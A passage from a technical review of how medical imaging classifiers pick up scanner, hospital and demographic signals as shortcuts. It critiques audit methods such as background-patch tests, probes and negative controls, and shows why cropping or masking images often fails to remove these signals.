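Differences between scanners can show up in the output of a network that was never trained to detect them. Badgeley and colleagues passed their hip X-rays through a network trained only on everyday photographs, then found the direction in which its output varied most between X-rays. The model of scanner used explained 59 per cent of the variation in that direction. When they plotted similar X-rays close together, the points clustered by scanner, with smaller clusters for left and right hips.

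These tests measure detectability but not utility.

### Classifying patches of background

Another test checks both whether a trace can be detected and whether it helps predict the diagnosis. Researchers cut a small patch from a part of each image that should show no disease, label the patch with the diagnosis of the whole image, and train a network on the patches alone. If the network predicts the diagnosis of new patches better than chance, something other than visible disease separates the classes. The researchers don't need to know what it is or have any record of the scanner.

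Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, trained networks on small, seemingly blank patches of images from several public collections. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) give some of the results in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. For Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images in eight classes, a network trained on patches of 20 by 20 pixels chose the right class 30.75 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. For a set of face photographs taken under controlled lighting, a network identified the person from a corner patch 87.8 per cent of the time, against 3.6 per cent by chance.

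The Kvasir result shows that the corners contain some information about the class, but not where that information comes from or how much a model trained on whole images would use it.

### Thirteen cancer datasets

Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, extended the test to 13 public cancer datasets, including skin photographs, stained tissue, breast ultrasound and chest CT. They cut 20 by 20 pixel patches from the four corners and the centre of every image and trained four standard networks on the patches from each position. Each task had two possible answers, so they treated 50 per cent as chance level. Most patch results were higher, some as high as 93 per cent, and they concluded that the bias was widespread in every type of image.

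Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because 50 per cent accuracy is the wrong baseline when one class is larger than the other. If 80 per cent of the images in a dataset show no cancer, a network that always answers "no cancer" is right 80 per cent of the time without using the images.

Several of the results look as if the network assigned every patch to the same class. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs, all four networks scored 93.42 per cent on all four corners. Sixteen separately trained networks are unlikely to agree so exactly if they are detecting a faint signal, but they would if each assigned every patch to the same class. On another skin dataset, ISIC-2016, one network scored 80.21 per cent at all five positions. On ISIC-2017, the same network did slightly better on patches (about 80.5 per cent) than on whole photographs (79.83 per cent), and assigning every patch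 to one class could produce that result too.

For some datasets, the published figures are enough to check. Recall is the share of positive images (usually those with cancer) that the network labels positive, and precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct. Together with the accuracy, they determine how many of the test images were positive:

share positive = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

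This gives the accuracy of a network that always chooses the larger class. The table shows one patch result for each of four datasets, and the last column gives the calculated baseline.

| Dataset | Network and patch | Accuracy | Recall | Always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | VGG16, upper left | 72% | 99.8% | 69% |
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | Inception V3, bottom left | 81% | 100% | 81% |
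| ISIC-2018 (skin) | VGG16, upper left | 63% | 8% | 62% |
| ISIC-2019 (skin) | VGG16, centre | 64% | 5% | 65% |

In all four cases the network gave nearly every patch the same label. Some other networks did a little better. On PathMNIST, for example, VGG16 correctly labelled about a fifth of the smaller class and 97 per cent of the larger one.

The PathMNIST and ISIC figures in the table come from experiments that Okonoda and colleagues repeated with equally large classes. This should have solved the problem, but the calculation shows that the classes were still unequal in the test images. Perhaps they balanced only the training images. For ISIC-2018, the result of about 63 per cent at every position is therefore no evidence of a signal. For ISIC-2019, Okonoda and colleagues describe most of the patch results as close to chance.

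The balanced runs look stronger for two other datasets. With 405 BreakHis images per class, most networks scored 70 to 80 per cent on patches, and with 458 DermaMNIST images per class, many scored over 90 per cent. Both results would be well above chance if the test images were also balanced. If the test images had the original mix of classes, the BreakHis result would be only modestly above the baseline of 69 per cent, and the DermaMNIST result might not be above its baseline.

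The tables also contain mistakes. The figures for the balanced breast ultrasound dataset are identical to those for ISIC-2018, with some row labels switched, so they can't be used as evidence about ultrasound. In the PathMNIST and ISIC-2019 tables, the headings for recall, precision and F1 (a kind of average of recall and precision) are in the wrong order. As printed, one F1 is 100 per cent while the recall is 81 and the precision 90, which is impossible. The table above uses the order in which the F1 values match the recall and precision.

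Even a result clearly above chance may not come from acquisition, because many of these patches aren't background. The chest CT images are centred on a lung nodule, so the centre patch may contain part of it. Skin in the corner of a photograph is still the patient's, and its colour and sun damage are related to the risk of cancer. Tumours often have more and darker nuclei, which changes the colour of a patch of stained tissue. In a dataset of small tiles from breast tissue, every network scored over 89 per cent on whole tiles and about 85 per cent or more on patches, possibly because a small piece of tumour still looks like tumour.

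Another weakness of BreakHis is that its 7,909 images come from only 82 patients. Okonoda and colleagues describe an ordinary 80/10/10 split of the images. If they did not keep each patient's images in the same subset, a network could do well by recognising the colour of a slide that was also in its training data.

A more convincing test would use patches of bare glass or of the air around the body, keep each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many images are in each class.

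### Transforming the whole image

For images with no background to cut out, Erukude and colleagues propose training one network on the original images and another on altered copies, then comparing their accuracy. One alteration is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Another is a wavelet transform, which separates an image into a coarse version and layers of finer detail. They expected these changes to damage the visible content more than they damage traces of the imaging process, so accuracy that stays the same or rises on the altered copies would suggest bias.

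They tested the idea on six datasets. With both alterations, accuracy fell from 59 to 49.5 per cent on one set of varied photographs and from 85 to 70.6 per cent on another. It stayed at 100 per cent for objects photographed on a turntable and rose from 70 to 80 per cent for faces photographed in controlled conditions. For lung CT scans, the only medical dataset, accuracy went from 70 to 70.5 per cent.

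The results separate varied photographs from images taken in a controlled way, but nearly all medical images are taken in a controlled way. Erukude and colleagues would need a medical dataset without bias on which accuracy falls to show that the test detects bias. The signs of disease might also survive the transforms. Erukude and colleagues do warn that a negative result doesn't rule out bias.

A related test in Erukude's master's thesis (2024), *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, cuts each image into tiles and shuffles them. This breaks up the shapes but leaves the texture within each tile.

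### Testing for contrast and sharpness

None of these tests identifies which image property reveals the scanner. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built networks that each detect one property. They randomly split 46,894 chest X-rays with no reported disease into two halves, changed the contrast in one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the split was random, the network could only use contrast. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness.

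Zhang and colleagues then ran these "shortcut detectives" on COVID-19 datasets. If a network that has learned only about contrast can separate the infected patients from the others, the two groups of X-rays differ in contrast. Because pneumonia also changes the contrast of the lungs, a detective that responded to it would raise false alarms. They therefore first checked that the detectives scored close to 0.5 on a dataset where both groups came from the same hospitals and period. When they added a difference in contrast or sharpness between the groups in that dataset, the detectives separated them perfectly.

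On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, the sharpness detective had an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On three collections curated by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. These three may still contain other shortcuts, because each detective responds only to the property its makers chose to test.

### Probes and negative controls

Researchers can also test for a signal inside a trained model. They freeze the model, record the numbers that one of its layers produces for each image, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the scanner or site from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the scanner or site, but the model did not necessarily learn to recognise it during training.

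Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested that conclusion on MRI scans of 546 people from six sites in an autism study. Two of the models had been through pretraining, a first round of training on a large collection of scans without diagnostic labels. One had learned from about 41,000 brain MRI scans and the other from CT scans. Rahbar scored the probes on a scale that corrects for guessing:

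score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

Balanced accuracy is the share of each site's images that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over the K sites. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96 per cent.

At the deepest layer, the site score was 0.948 for the brain model and 0.926 for the CT model. No score for age, sex or autism diagnosis was above 0.41 at any layer.

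Rahbar then ran two negative controls, which show how well the probe does without pretraining, the supposed cause. The first used the same network with random weights, so the network had learned nothing from any image. Its site score was 0.956. For the second, Rahbar used no network and shrank each scan to 12 by 12 by 12 points, then gave the brightness values directly to the probe, which scored 0.95.

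A random network can help identify a scan's site because it applies the same arbitrary filters to every scan. Scans that differ usually produce different outputs, and the probe learns which outputs belong to which site.

The controls therefore show that the high score reflects a site signal already present in the scans, not one that pretraining created. Cleaner pretraining data would not remove this signal. Removing it would require changing the scans or the model's output.

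The shrunken scans also suggest that some of the signal is coarse. Their points are about 14 millimetres apart, so they have lost the fine grain of the image and retain mainly overall brightness, coarse contrast and the position of the head. Rahbar had not removed the skull, evened out the brightness or aligned the brains. Kushol and colleagues did all three, and their networks could still identify the manufacturer, so coarse differences like these are probably not the only signal in brain MRI.

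The sites also recruited different people. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis left the site score nearly unchanged, but unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute to it. The result held at six other sites, where the untrained network scored 0.88 and the pretrained ones 0.87 and 0.79. Rahbar tested only two pretrained models, both of the same design, so pretraining might add site information in other models.

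Rahbar also tested whether the pretrained models captured any clinical or demographic attribute better than the untrained one. With a single random split, the pretrained models were clearly ahead in 5 of 30 comparisons. Averaged over 50 splits, they were ahead in only one, and the ranges overlapped. Running a probe only once, without an untrained control, can easily overstate the benefit of pretraining.

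### Changing the test set

The easiest way to test whether a diagnostic model uses the signal is to report its results separately for each device or hospital. Zech and colleagues did this in their pneumonia study and found that the pooled score was misleadingly high.

Researchers can also choose test images so that the link between device and disease disappears or reverses. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a model that recognises only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.76. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 if both hospitals had the same disease rate in the test set, and to 0.24 if they swapped disease rates. A model that detects only the disease should score about the same on all three sets, so the size of the fall indicates how much a model relies on the hospital.

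This kind of test discards a lot of data. Badgeley and colleagues began with 5,970 test X-rays and had 411 left after matching patients with and without fractures on every recorded variable. In the two-hospital example, hospital B has only 20 diseased patients, which limits the precision of any balanced test. If every diseased patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, a balanced test set is impossible.

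Matching can also make the task itself harder. Patients without fractures who are as old and frail as the fracture patients may have worn or thin bones, which are harder to tell from broken ones. Some of the fall in AUROC may come from this added difficulty rather than from the loss of a shortcut. Researchers also can't match patients on variables that nobody recorded.

A second experiment by Biondetti and colleagues shows that a model can do worse on another device without using a shortcut. They added artificial spheres, about as dense as a tumour or a bleed, to half of the head scans from each manufacturer and trained networks to detect them. To make the task harder, they made some of the spheres smaller and fainter. The table gives the AUROC of networks trained only on GE scans.

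| Task | Tested on GE | Tested on Siemens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.987 | 0.919 |
| Medium | 0.974 | 0.826 |
| Hard | 0.957 | 0.784 |

On the medium and hard tasks, these networks reported a sphere in more than half of the Siemens scans that had none. They could not have learned to use the manufacturer as a shortcut, because every training scan came from GE and half of them had a sphere. They had presumably learned a way of detecting spheres that didn't suit Siemens images.

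The effect was not equal in both directions. Networks trained only on Siemens scans did slightly better on GE scans than on Siemens scans in the easy and medium tasks. Many networks failed to learn the harder tasks, and Biondetti and colleagues kept the best six of each kind out of about 300, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

### COVID-19 and external validation

External validation has the same ambiguity. The best-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly.

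DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 X-rays of infected patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from their own source and worse on the first dataset, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data came from the same region.

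DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. They found the same gap with simpler networks, and again when they counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray. The second result made it less likely that the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently.

More direct evidence came from editing the X-rays. Radiographers place a marker in the image to show left or right, and its style differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient and left the rest of each image alone. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. This is strong evidence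 that the network used the markers. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to be in the infected patients' X-rays, also raised the odds.

In the same study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify the X-ray view (from the front or from behind), and these networks worked well on images from new hospitals. If sicker patients get the same view everywhere, a diagnostic model can use the view as a shortcut and still pass external validation, so good external results do not prove that a model is sound.

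These early models were built from hastily assembled data, and their failure doesn't mean that every COVID-19 dataset has the same fault. Zhang and colleagues later compared two models. One, trained on COVIDx, had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The other, trained on patients who all came from one health system in the same months, scored lower on its own test images (0.78) but much higher on the outside collections (0.75 to 0.79). The first model's perfect score should have raised suspicion, since many people with COVID-19 have no visible signs of it on an X-ray.

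DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset also took its infected patients from BIMCV, one of those outside collections, but its uninfected patients came from an older collection at a single hospital. Zhang and colleagues used infected and uninfected patients from the same 11 hospitals and found little difference in contrast or sharpness. The choice of comparison patients may have created much of the problem.

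### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours an image according to how much each part contributed to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method that compares the image with many reference images. For each pixel, it multiplies the difference from the reference by how strongly the output responds to that pixel, then averages the results. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image, which gave the researchers the idea of swapping the markers.

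Heat maps are good at finding cues such as markers, which have a definite place where no disease should be. They are much less useful for a cue that runs through the whole image. A scanner's grain, for example, is present in the lungs too, so a map that highlights the lungs looks the same whether the model has detected pneumonia or recognised the scanner. Changes in contrast are even harder to trace, because pneumonia also appears as a change in contrast.

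Zech and colleagues ran into this problem with the network that identified the hospital. They divided each X-ray into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each one indicated the correct hospital system. In 100 X-rays, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty, so a map of these results would have been coloured almost everywhere. In at least one X-ray, all 49 regions met that threshold.

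To make the maps readable, the researchers subtracted the average over the image, which left only the regions that stood out. The resulting pictures highlighted a metal marker in the corner, although most of the image also identified the hospital. Someone who saw only those pictures might reasonably have concluded that covering the marker would solve the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to turn X-rays of uninfected patients into convincing X-rays of infected ones, and the reverse. Comparing an image before and after shows how the two groups differ, including diffuse differences that a heat map can miss. The network changed the markers and the brightness at the borders, but it also changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease would. The comparison shows which differences a model could use, but a separate test, such as the marker swap, is needed to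 show which ones it does use.

### Audit tools

Some free software now combines several of these tests. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods, many of which need only the numbers a model produces for each image. When they tested the methods on artificial data with no shortcut, three raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms. On chest X-rays, they tested for sex, age and race, so how well the software detects scanners is still unknown.

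Testing for the scanner also requires knowing which scanner took each image, and the records may be poor. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used data from 39 centres in seven countries to build a tool that checks X-rays and compares them with their file headers. The header field meant to describe the view did so for only 56.5 per cent of the X-rays. In 2.9 per cent of those, it would have led a researcher to label a side view as a frontal one.

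## Why can cropping or masking leave the signal in place?

When an audit shows that a model can identify the scanner, the simplest remedy is to remove the part of the image that reveals it. Cropping keeps a rectangle of the image and discards the rest. Masking blanks out everything outside a chosen region, such as the lungs, or everything inside it. Both can remove letters in a corner, but they often leave other signals, for three reasons. Traces that span the whole image, such as noise, are also in the pixels that remain. The crop or mask can add a cue of its own, such as the outline of an organ. The organ itself may also look different at different hospitals for reasons unrelated to the disease.

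### How much noise survives a crop

Suppose scanners A and B differ only in their noise. Each pixel has independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of σ on A and 1.01σ on B. Nobody could see this difference, but a program can estimate the noise from the standard deviation of the pixel values in an evenly lit area.

The estimate varies from image to image. With n pixels, the estimated variance has a typical error of σ²√(2/n). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so its error is smaller by a factor of 2σ:

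standard error = σ²√(2/n) ÷ 2σ = σ/√(2n)

Here the AUROC is the chance that an image from B gives a higher estimate than one from A. The gap between the two estimates averages 0.01σ. Both estimates have errors, so the error of the gap is √2 times as large as that of a single estimate, which makes it σ/√n. Therefore

AUROC ≈ Φ(0.01σ ÷ (σ/√n)) = Φ(0.01 × √n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, for which √n is 224 and the AUROC is Φ(2.24), or about 0.99. A crop of 1 per cent of the area has about 502 pixels, which gives Φ(0.22), or about 0.59.

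| Part of the image kept | Pixels | AUROC, noise differs by 1% | AUROC, noise differs by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50,176 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 12,544 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| A hundredth | 502 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

A crop therefore weakens a faint trace but barely affects a strong one. With a 10 per cent difference in noise, even a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the size used in the background tests described earlier, gives an AUROC of about 0.97. In contrast, a letter in the corner is completely removed by a crop that excludes the corner.

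Noise is harder to measure in real images because a program has to separate it from the anatomy, and because blur makes neighbouring pixels fluctuate together, so an image contains fewer independent measurements than pixels. But real scanners also differ in sharpness, contrast and the coarseness of their grain, and a network can combine all of these differences. Shrinking the images by averaging blocks of pixels doesn't equalise the noise between two scanners. It reduces the noise of both by the same factor, so a 10 per cent difference stays at 10 per cent, although there are fewer pixels to measure it from.

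### Recognising the source from the lungs or from the margins

Dack and Dai tested whether cropping a chest X-ray to the lungs hides which collection it came from. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of four public collections: the NIH set, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. They used software to locate the lungs and cropped each image to the smallest rectangle that contained both. They also put black patches over the top two corners of every crop, where machine markings most often appear. Their best network still identified the correct collection 99.28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

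With everything blacked out except the lungs, the heart and the large vessels next to them, the network was still right 98.96 per cent of the time. Larger corner patches made almost no difference to the result for the crops (99.25 and 99.15 per cent). Shrinking the crops lowered its accuracy only to 97.35 per cent at 64 by 64 pixels and 93.67 per cent at 32 by 32.

Two further experiments indicate what kind of signal remained. When Dack and Dai cut the crops into tiles and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up the anatomy but keeps the texture within each tile, the score was still 97.81 per cent. When they shuffled every pixel, which destroys texture and leaves only the mix of grey levels, it fell to 62.5 per cent for the crops and 57.8 per cent for the lungs and heart. Most of the signal therefore depends on how nearby pixels relate to each other, but the grey levels alone are enough to do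 much better than guessing.

Some of this signal may come from the patients, because the four collections cover different hospitals and two countries. But differences between patients seem unlikely to explain nearly perfect recognition, especially after the tiles have been shuffled.

The opposite test is to hide the lungs and keep the margins. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, did this early in the pandemic with four collections, including the public repository that supplied most teams' COVID-19 images. They scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the centre with a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels, and trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. The AUROC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections, and above 0.99 for most. A network trained to detect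 COVID-19 on a mixture of these collections could therefore perform very well without using any information from the lungs.

They also trimmed the top and bottom of each image, because its proportions might identify the collection it came from, evened out the contrast, and used a smaller black square. The AUROC still ranged from 0.92 to 0.997, but the network correctly identified only 59 of the 144 images in the COVID-19 repository, down from 88. Because AUROC can stay high while individual classifications get worse, it is useful to report both AUROC and the number of correct classifications.

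In a final experiment, still with the lungs hidden, they trained networks to separate the COVID-19 repository from two of the other collections and tested them on the third. The AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.68, and the networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. The networks had apparently learned to recognize the two other collections used in training and labelled anything else as COVID-19.

Together, the two studies show that chest X-rays from different collections can differ both inside and outside the lungs, so cropping to the lungs may not remove the signal that identifies the source.

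### Diagnosis without the diseased part

A dataset's source is only a possible shortcut. Removing the diseased region and testing whether a network can still make the diagnosis gives more direct evidence. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in stages with two collections of skin photographs in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They first blacked out the mole, which left its outline visible. They then covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but not the size. Finally, they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, so that it covered about 70 per cent of the picture. They trained and tested a separate network on each version.

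The scores fell at each stage, but even with the largest rectangles the networks' AUROC was above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a published set of 100 complete photographs. Networks given entirely black images scored 0.50, the level expected by chance. The networks also did better than chance when they were trained on one collection and tested on the other, which suggests that the two collections share some cues.

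The dermatologists judged different photographs, so the comparison with them is less dramatic than it sounds. One of the two collections is a teaching atlas, which probably contains unusually clear examples. The surrounding skin can also contain medical information. Still, Bissoto and colleagues found that networks given only the skin around the mole did better than networks given only maps of the features dermatologists look for. They suspected that the networks used traces of how the photographs were taken, such as rulers, ink, gel bubbles and dark corners, but did not test which ones.

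Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, ran similar experiments on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the complete image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and the last two again with a rectangle instead of the exact lung outline. With a black rectangle over both lungs, the AUROC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60. The area outside the rectangle therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than these three facts did.

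Some of that information may be real evidence of disease. Fluid collects around the lungs, and a mask that follows their outline can leave some of it visible, along with the whole heart. To check this, Sourget and colleagues showed a selection of images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In images without the lungs, the resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. This test used one reader and a small sample, so it can't rule out subtle signs of disease, but it makes it unlikely that obvious signs explain the networks' scores.

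Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, where their scores for some diseases were no better than chance. They may still have used the lungs in complete images, because isolated lungs on a black background look very different from anything in their training data. The networks' internal representations of complete images were more similar to those of images without lungs than to those of images with only lungs. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the lung masks by 50 pixels to include nearby tissue, the scores came close to those for complete images.

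Eye photographs gave a more reassuring result. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma on 1,345 photographs from three cameras. Doctors recognise glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc and 0.68 with the complete photograph. Without the disc it was 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle covered the disc, both close to chance. The cameras left visible differences in the margins, but the margins contained little useful information, and cropping to the disc appeared to help.

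### Cues that the crop or mask adds

A mask that follows an organ's edge clearly shows the organ's size and shape. Dack and Dai measured how much size and shape alone can reveal by replacing each X-ray with a map of its organs that kept none of the original grey levels. A network identified which collection an X-ray came from 86.61 per cent of the time using these maps, and 88.63 per cent of the time using thin white outlines on black. Each lung took up about 16 to 17 per cent of the average PadChest image, compared with 12 to 14 per cent in the three American collections. The difference could come from the patients, how deeply they breathed in, or how tightly the radiographer framed the chest. The software that drew the outlines may also make different errors on different collections.

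A mask cut to the edge of the optic disc creates the same problem, because it makes the disc's size very easy to measure, and size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues tested this on the network trained on discs alone. When they enlarged the masks of one class of test images by the smallest amount they tried, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 1.00, although the eyes were the same. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relies on it could do worse for populations that were rare in the training data.

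Covering a mole with a rectangle hides its outline but can still reveal its size. In the experiment on skin photographs, moles that did not fit within 250 by 250 pixels needed a larger rectangle, so the largest moles still had the largest rectangles. Each rectangle was also centred on the mole, and part of it fell outside the picture when the mole was near an edge. Even the most heavily masked images therefore contained a little information about the mole.

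Resizing crops can turn differences in size into differences in texture. A network usually needs all its images to have the same dimensions, so software must resize each crop. Suppose one patient's lungs fit in a square 400 pixels wide and another's in a square 250 pixels wide, with the same amount of noise in each pixel. If the software shrinks both crops to 224 pixels wide by averaging neighbouring pixels, it reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.8 in the first and 1.1 in the second, which leaves the second about 1.6 times as noisy as the first. Anything that affects the size of the lungs in the image, including the distance from the X-ray source, therefore also affects the noise.

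Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, found another cue at the border of a crop. They studied networks that mark which pixels belong to a mole, a task called segmentation. Such a network calculates each pixel's result from the pixels around it. At the edge, some of those neighbours don't exist, so most software fills in zeros (zero padding). The zeros produce distinctive values in a band around the image, which the network can use to detect that a pixel is near the edge.

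This does no harm if moles appear anywhere in the picture. But in ISIC 2017, a widely used set of skin photographs, most images are cropped with the mole in the centre, so pixels near the edge are almost always healthy skin. A network trained on these images learned to mark the edge as background. When Lin and colleagues tested it on crops where the mole reached the edge, its accuracy fell steadily with distance from the centre.

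Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by cropping differently. They divided each training photograph into quarters and used one at random, which often put the mole at an edge. The network trained on these images marked moles equally well across the picture. The fixed crop around the centre had created the shortcut, and random crops removed it because position no longer predicted the label. The same padding could reveal an object's position to a diagnostic network, but this experiment tested only segmentation.

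### When the organ itself is confounded

Even a perfect crop that adds no cues of its own keeps the organ, which may differ between the diseased and healthy groups for reasons other than the disease. Maguolo and Nanni describe an early COVID-19 dataset whose healthy X-rays came from children. If the infected patients are adults, a network can still separate the groups by age from images cropped to the lungs.

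The way an image is acquired can change how the organ itself looks. A bedside X-ray makes the heart look larger, and a crop around the heart keeps that enlargement. Rescaling the crop doesn't restore the heart's true size relative to the chest. If bedside imaging is associated with the diagnosis, that association remains after cropping.

Signs of treatment can also lie within the region. Sourget and colleagues found that a network used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, as evidence of an enlarged heart. A pacemaker's wires lead into the heart, so any crop that keeps the heart also keeps part of the shortcut. Someone could paint over the wires, but would first have to know that the network used them.

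### Race as a test of a diffuse signal

Patients report their own race, and researchers in this field generally treat race as a social category. Although race is not an acquisition artifact, it is a useful test of cropping because networks can predict it from X-rays while radiologists can't, and because researchers have looked for the signal in nearly every part of the image. The way hospitals take X-rays may also account for some of the signal.

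In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' race. The networks had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on collections they were not trained on. Body mass index, diagnoses and breast density each predicted race far less well. Limiting the brightness of the lightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference to the networks' performance.

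The researchers then filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were very blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images continued to do well even when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.91 for images reduced to a single band of detail, depending on the band's width and position.

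The same version reports what happened when the team divided each X-ray into a grid of nine equal squares. Blacking out any one of them and retraining the network left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. The team also trained networks on one square at a time, enlarged to the size of the whole image:

| Row of the grid | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
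| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Removing one of the nine squares has little effect because the other eight contain much of the same information. However, the signal isn't spread evenly. Gichoya and colleagues write that a ninth of the image was usually almost as good as all of it, which is fair for the top row of squares but not for the bottom row. Cropping the image to the bottom middle square would remove most of the signal, but also most of the lungs.

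Masking also weakened the signal considerably in another test. A network trained on complete X-rays had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on similar images, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs removed, and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs left. *Reading Race* reports no retraining on the masked images, so part of the drop is probably due to their differences from the training images. The networks trained on single squares had learned from cropped images, so their results better indicate how much information a crop leaves.

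In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded all of the image's structure and trained models only on the percentage of pixels at each grey level. They used 298,827 X-rays from three American academic centres and MIMIC-CXR. The best published AUROC was 0.77, for separating Black patients from all others.

That figure may be a misprint. The results list an accuracy of 68.5 per cent and an AUROC of 0.772 for this model, a set of decision trees, but 77.0 per cent and 0.684 for a neural network on the same data, so the two numbers for the trees may have been switched. If 0.77 is correct, the trees may have reached it partly by recognising the hospital, since they scored only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.66 on the other hospitals combined, and the proportion of Black patients differed between the sources. The results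 within individual sources, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, are safer evidence that grey levels alone contain some information about race, so a crop that keeps the tissue cannot be relied on to remove it.

### How much comes from the X-ray settings?

If hospitals image patients of different races differently, for example by taking more bedside X-rays of one group, part of this signal comes from acquisition. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that acquisition does affect race recognition, and that mitigating this effect reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in underserved groups. Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises Lotter's work as showing that technical factors such as the view contribute substantially to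 race recognition.

These settings don't seem to explain all of the signal. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race when they trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. Burns and colleagues limited one test to a single model of X-ray machine, a fixed tube voltage and a narrow range of exposure. A network given the complete images had an AUROC of 0.99 with or without these limits. But Burns and colleagues did not fix the view or how tightly the radiographer framed the chest, so acquisition could still have contributed.

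The same limits had an erratic effect on the models that used only grey-level counts. The neural network's AUROC for separating Black patients from all others was 0.75 with the voltage fixed, 0.68 with the exposure restricted and 0.40 with both. A score of 0.40 is well below chance and suggests a fault in the training or the reporting, so these results don't show how much of the grey-level signal comes from the settings.

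Nobody has yet clearly established how much of the race signal comes from the patient's body and how much from the imaging procedure. Cropping can leave either kind of signal in place, because both can be present throughout the image.

### A crop that helped a little

Sutariya and Petersen obtained a more encouraging result with a diagnostic model. They trained networks to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, using one frontal X-ray per patient. They compared networks trained on complete images, images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and images with everything outside the lungs masked. They also trained a probe to predict race from each network's internal numbers. They tested the networks and probes on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and 51,627 CheXpert images, and averaged the results of five training runs.

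| Images | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
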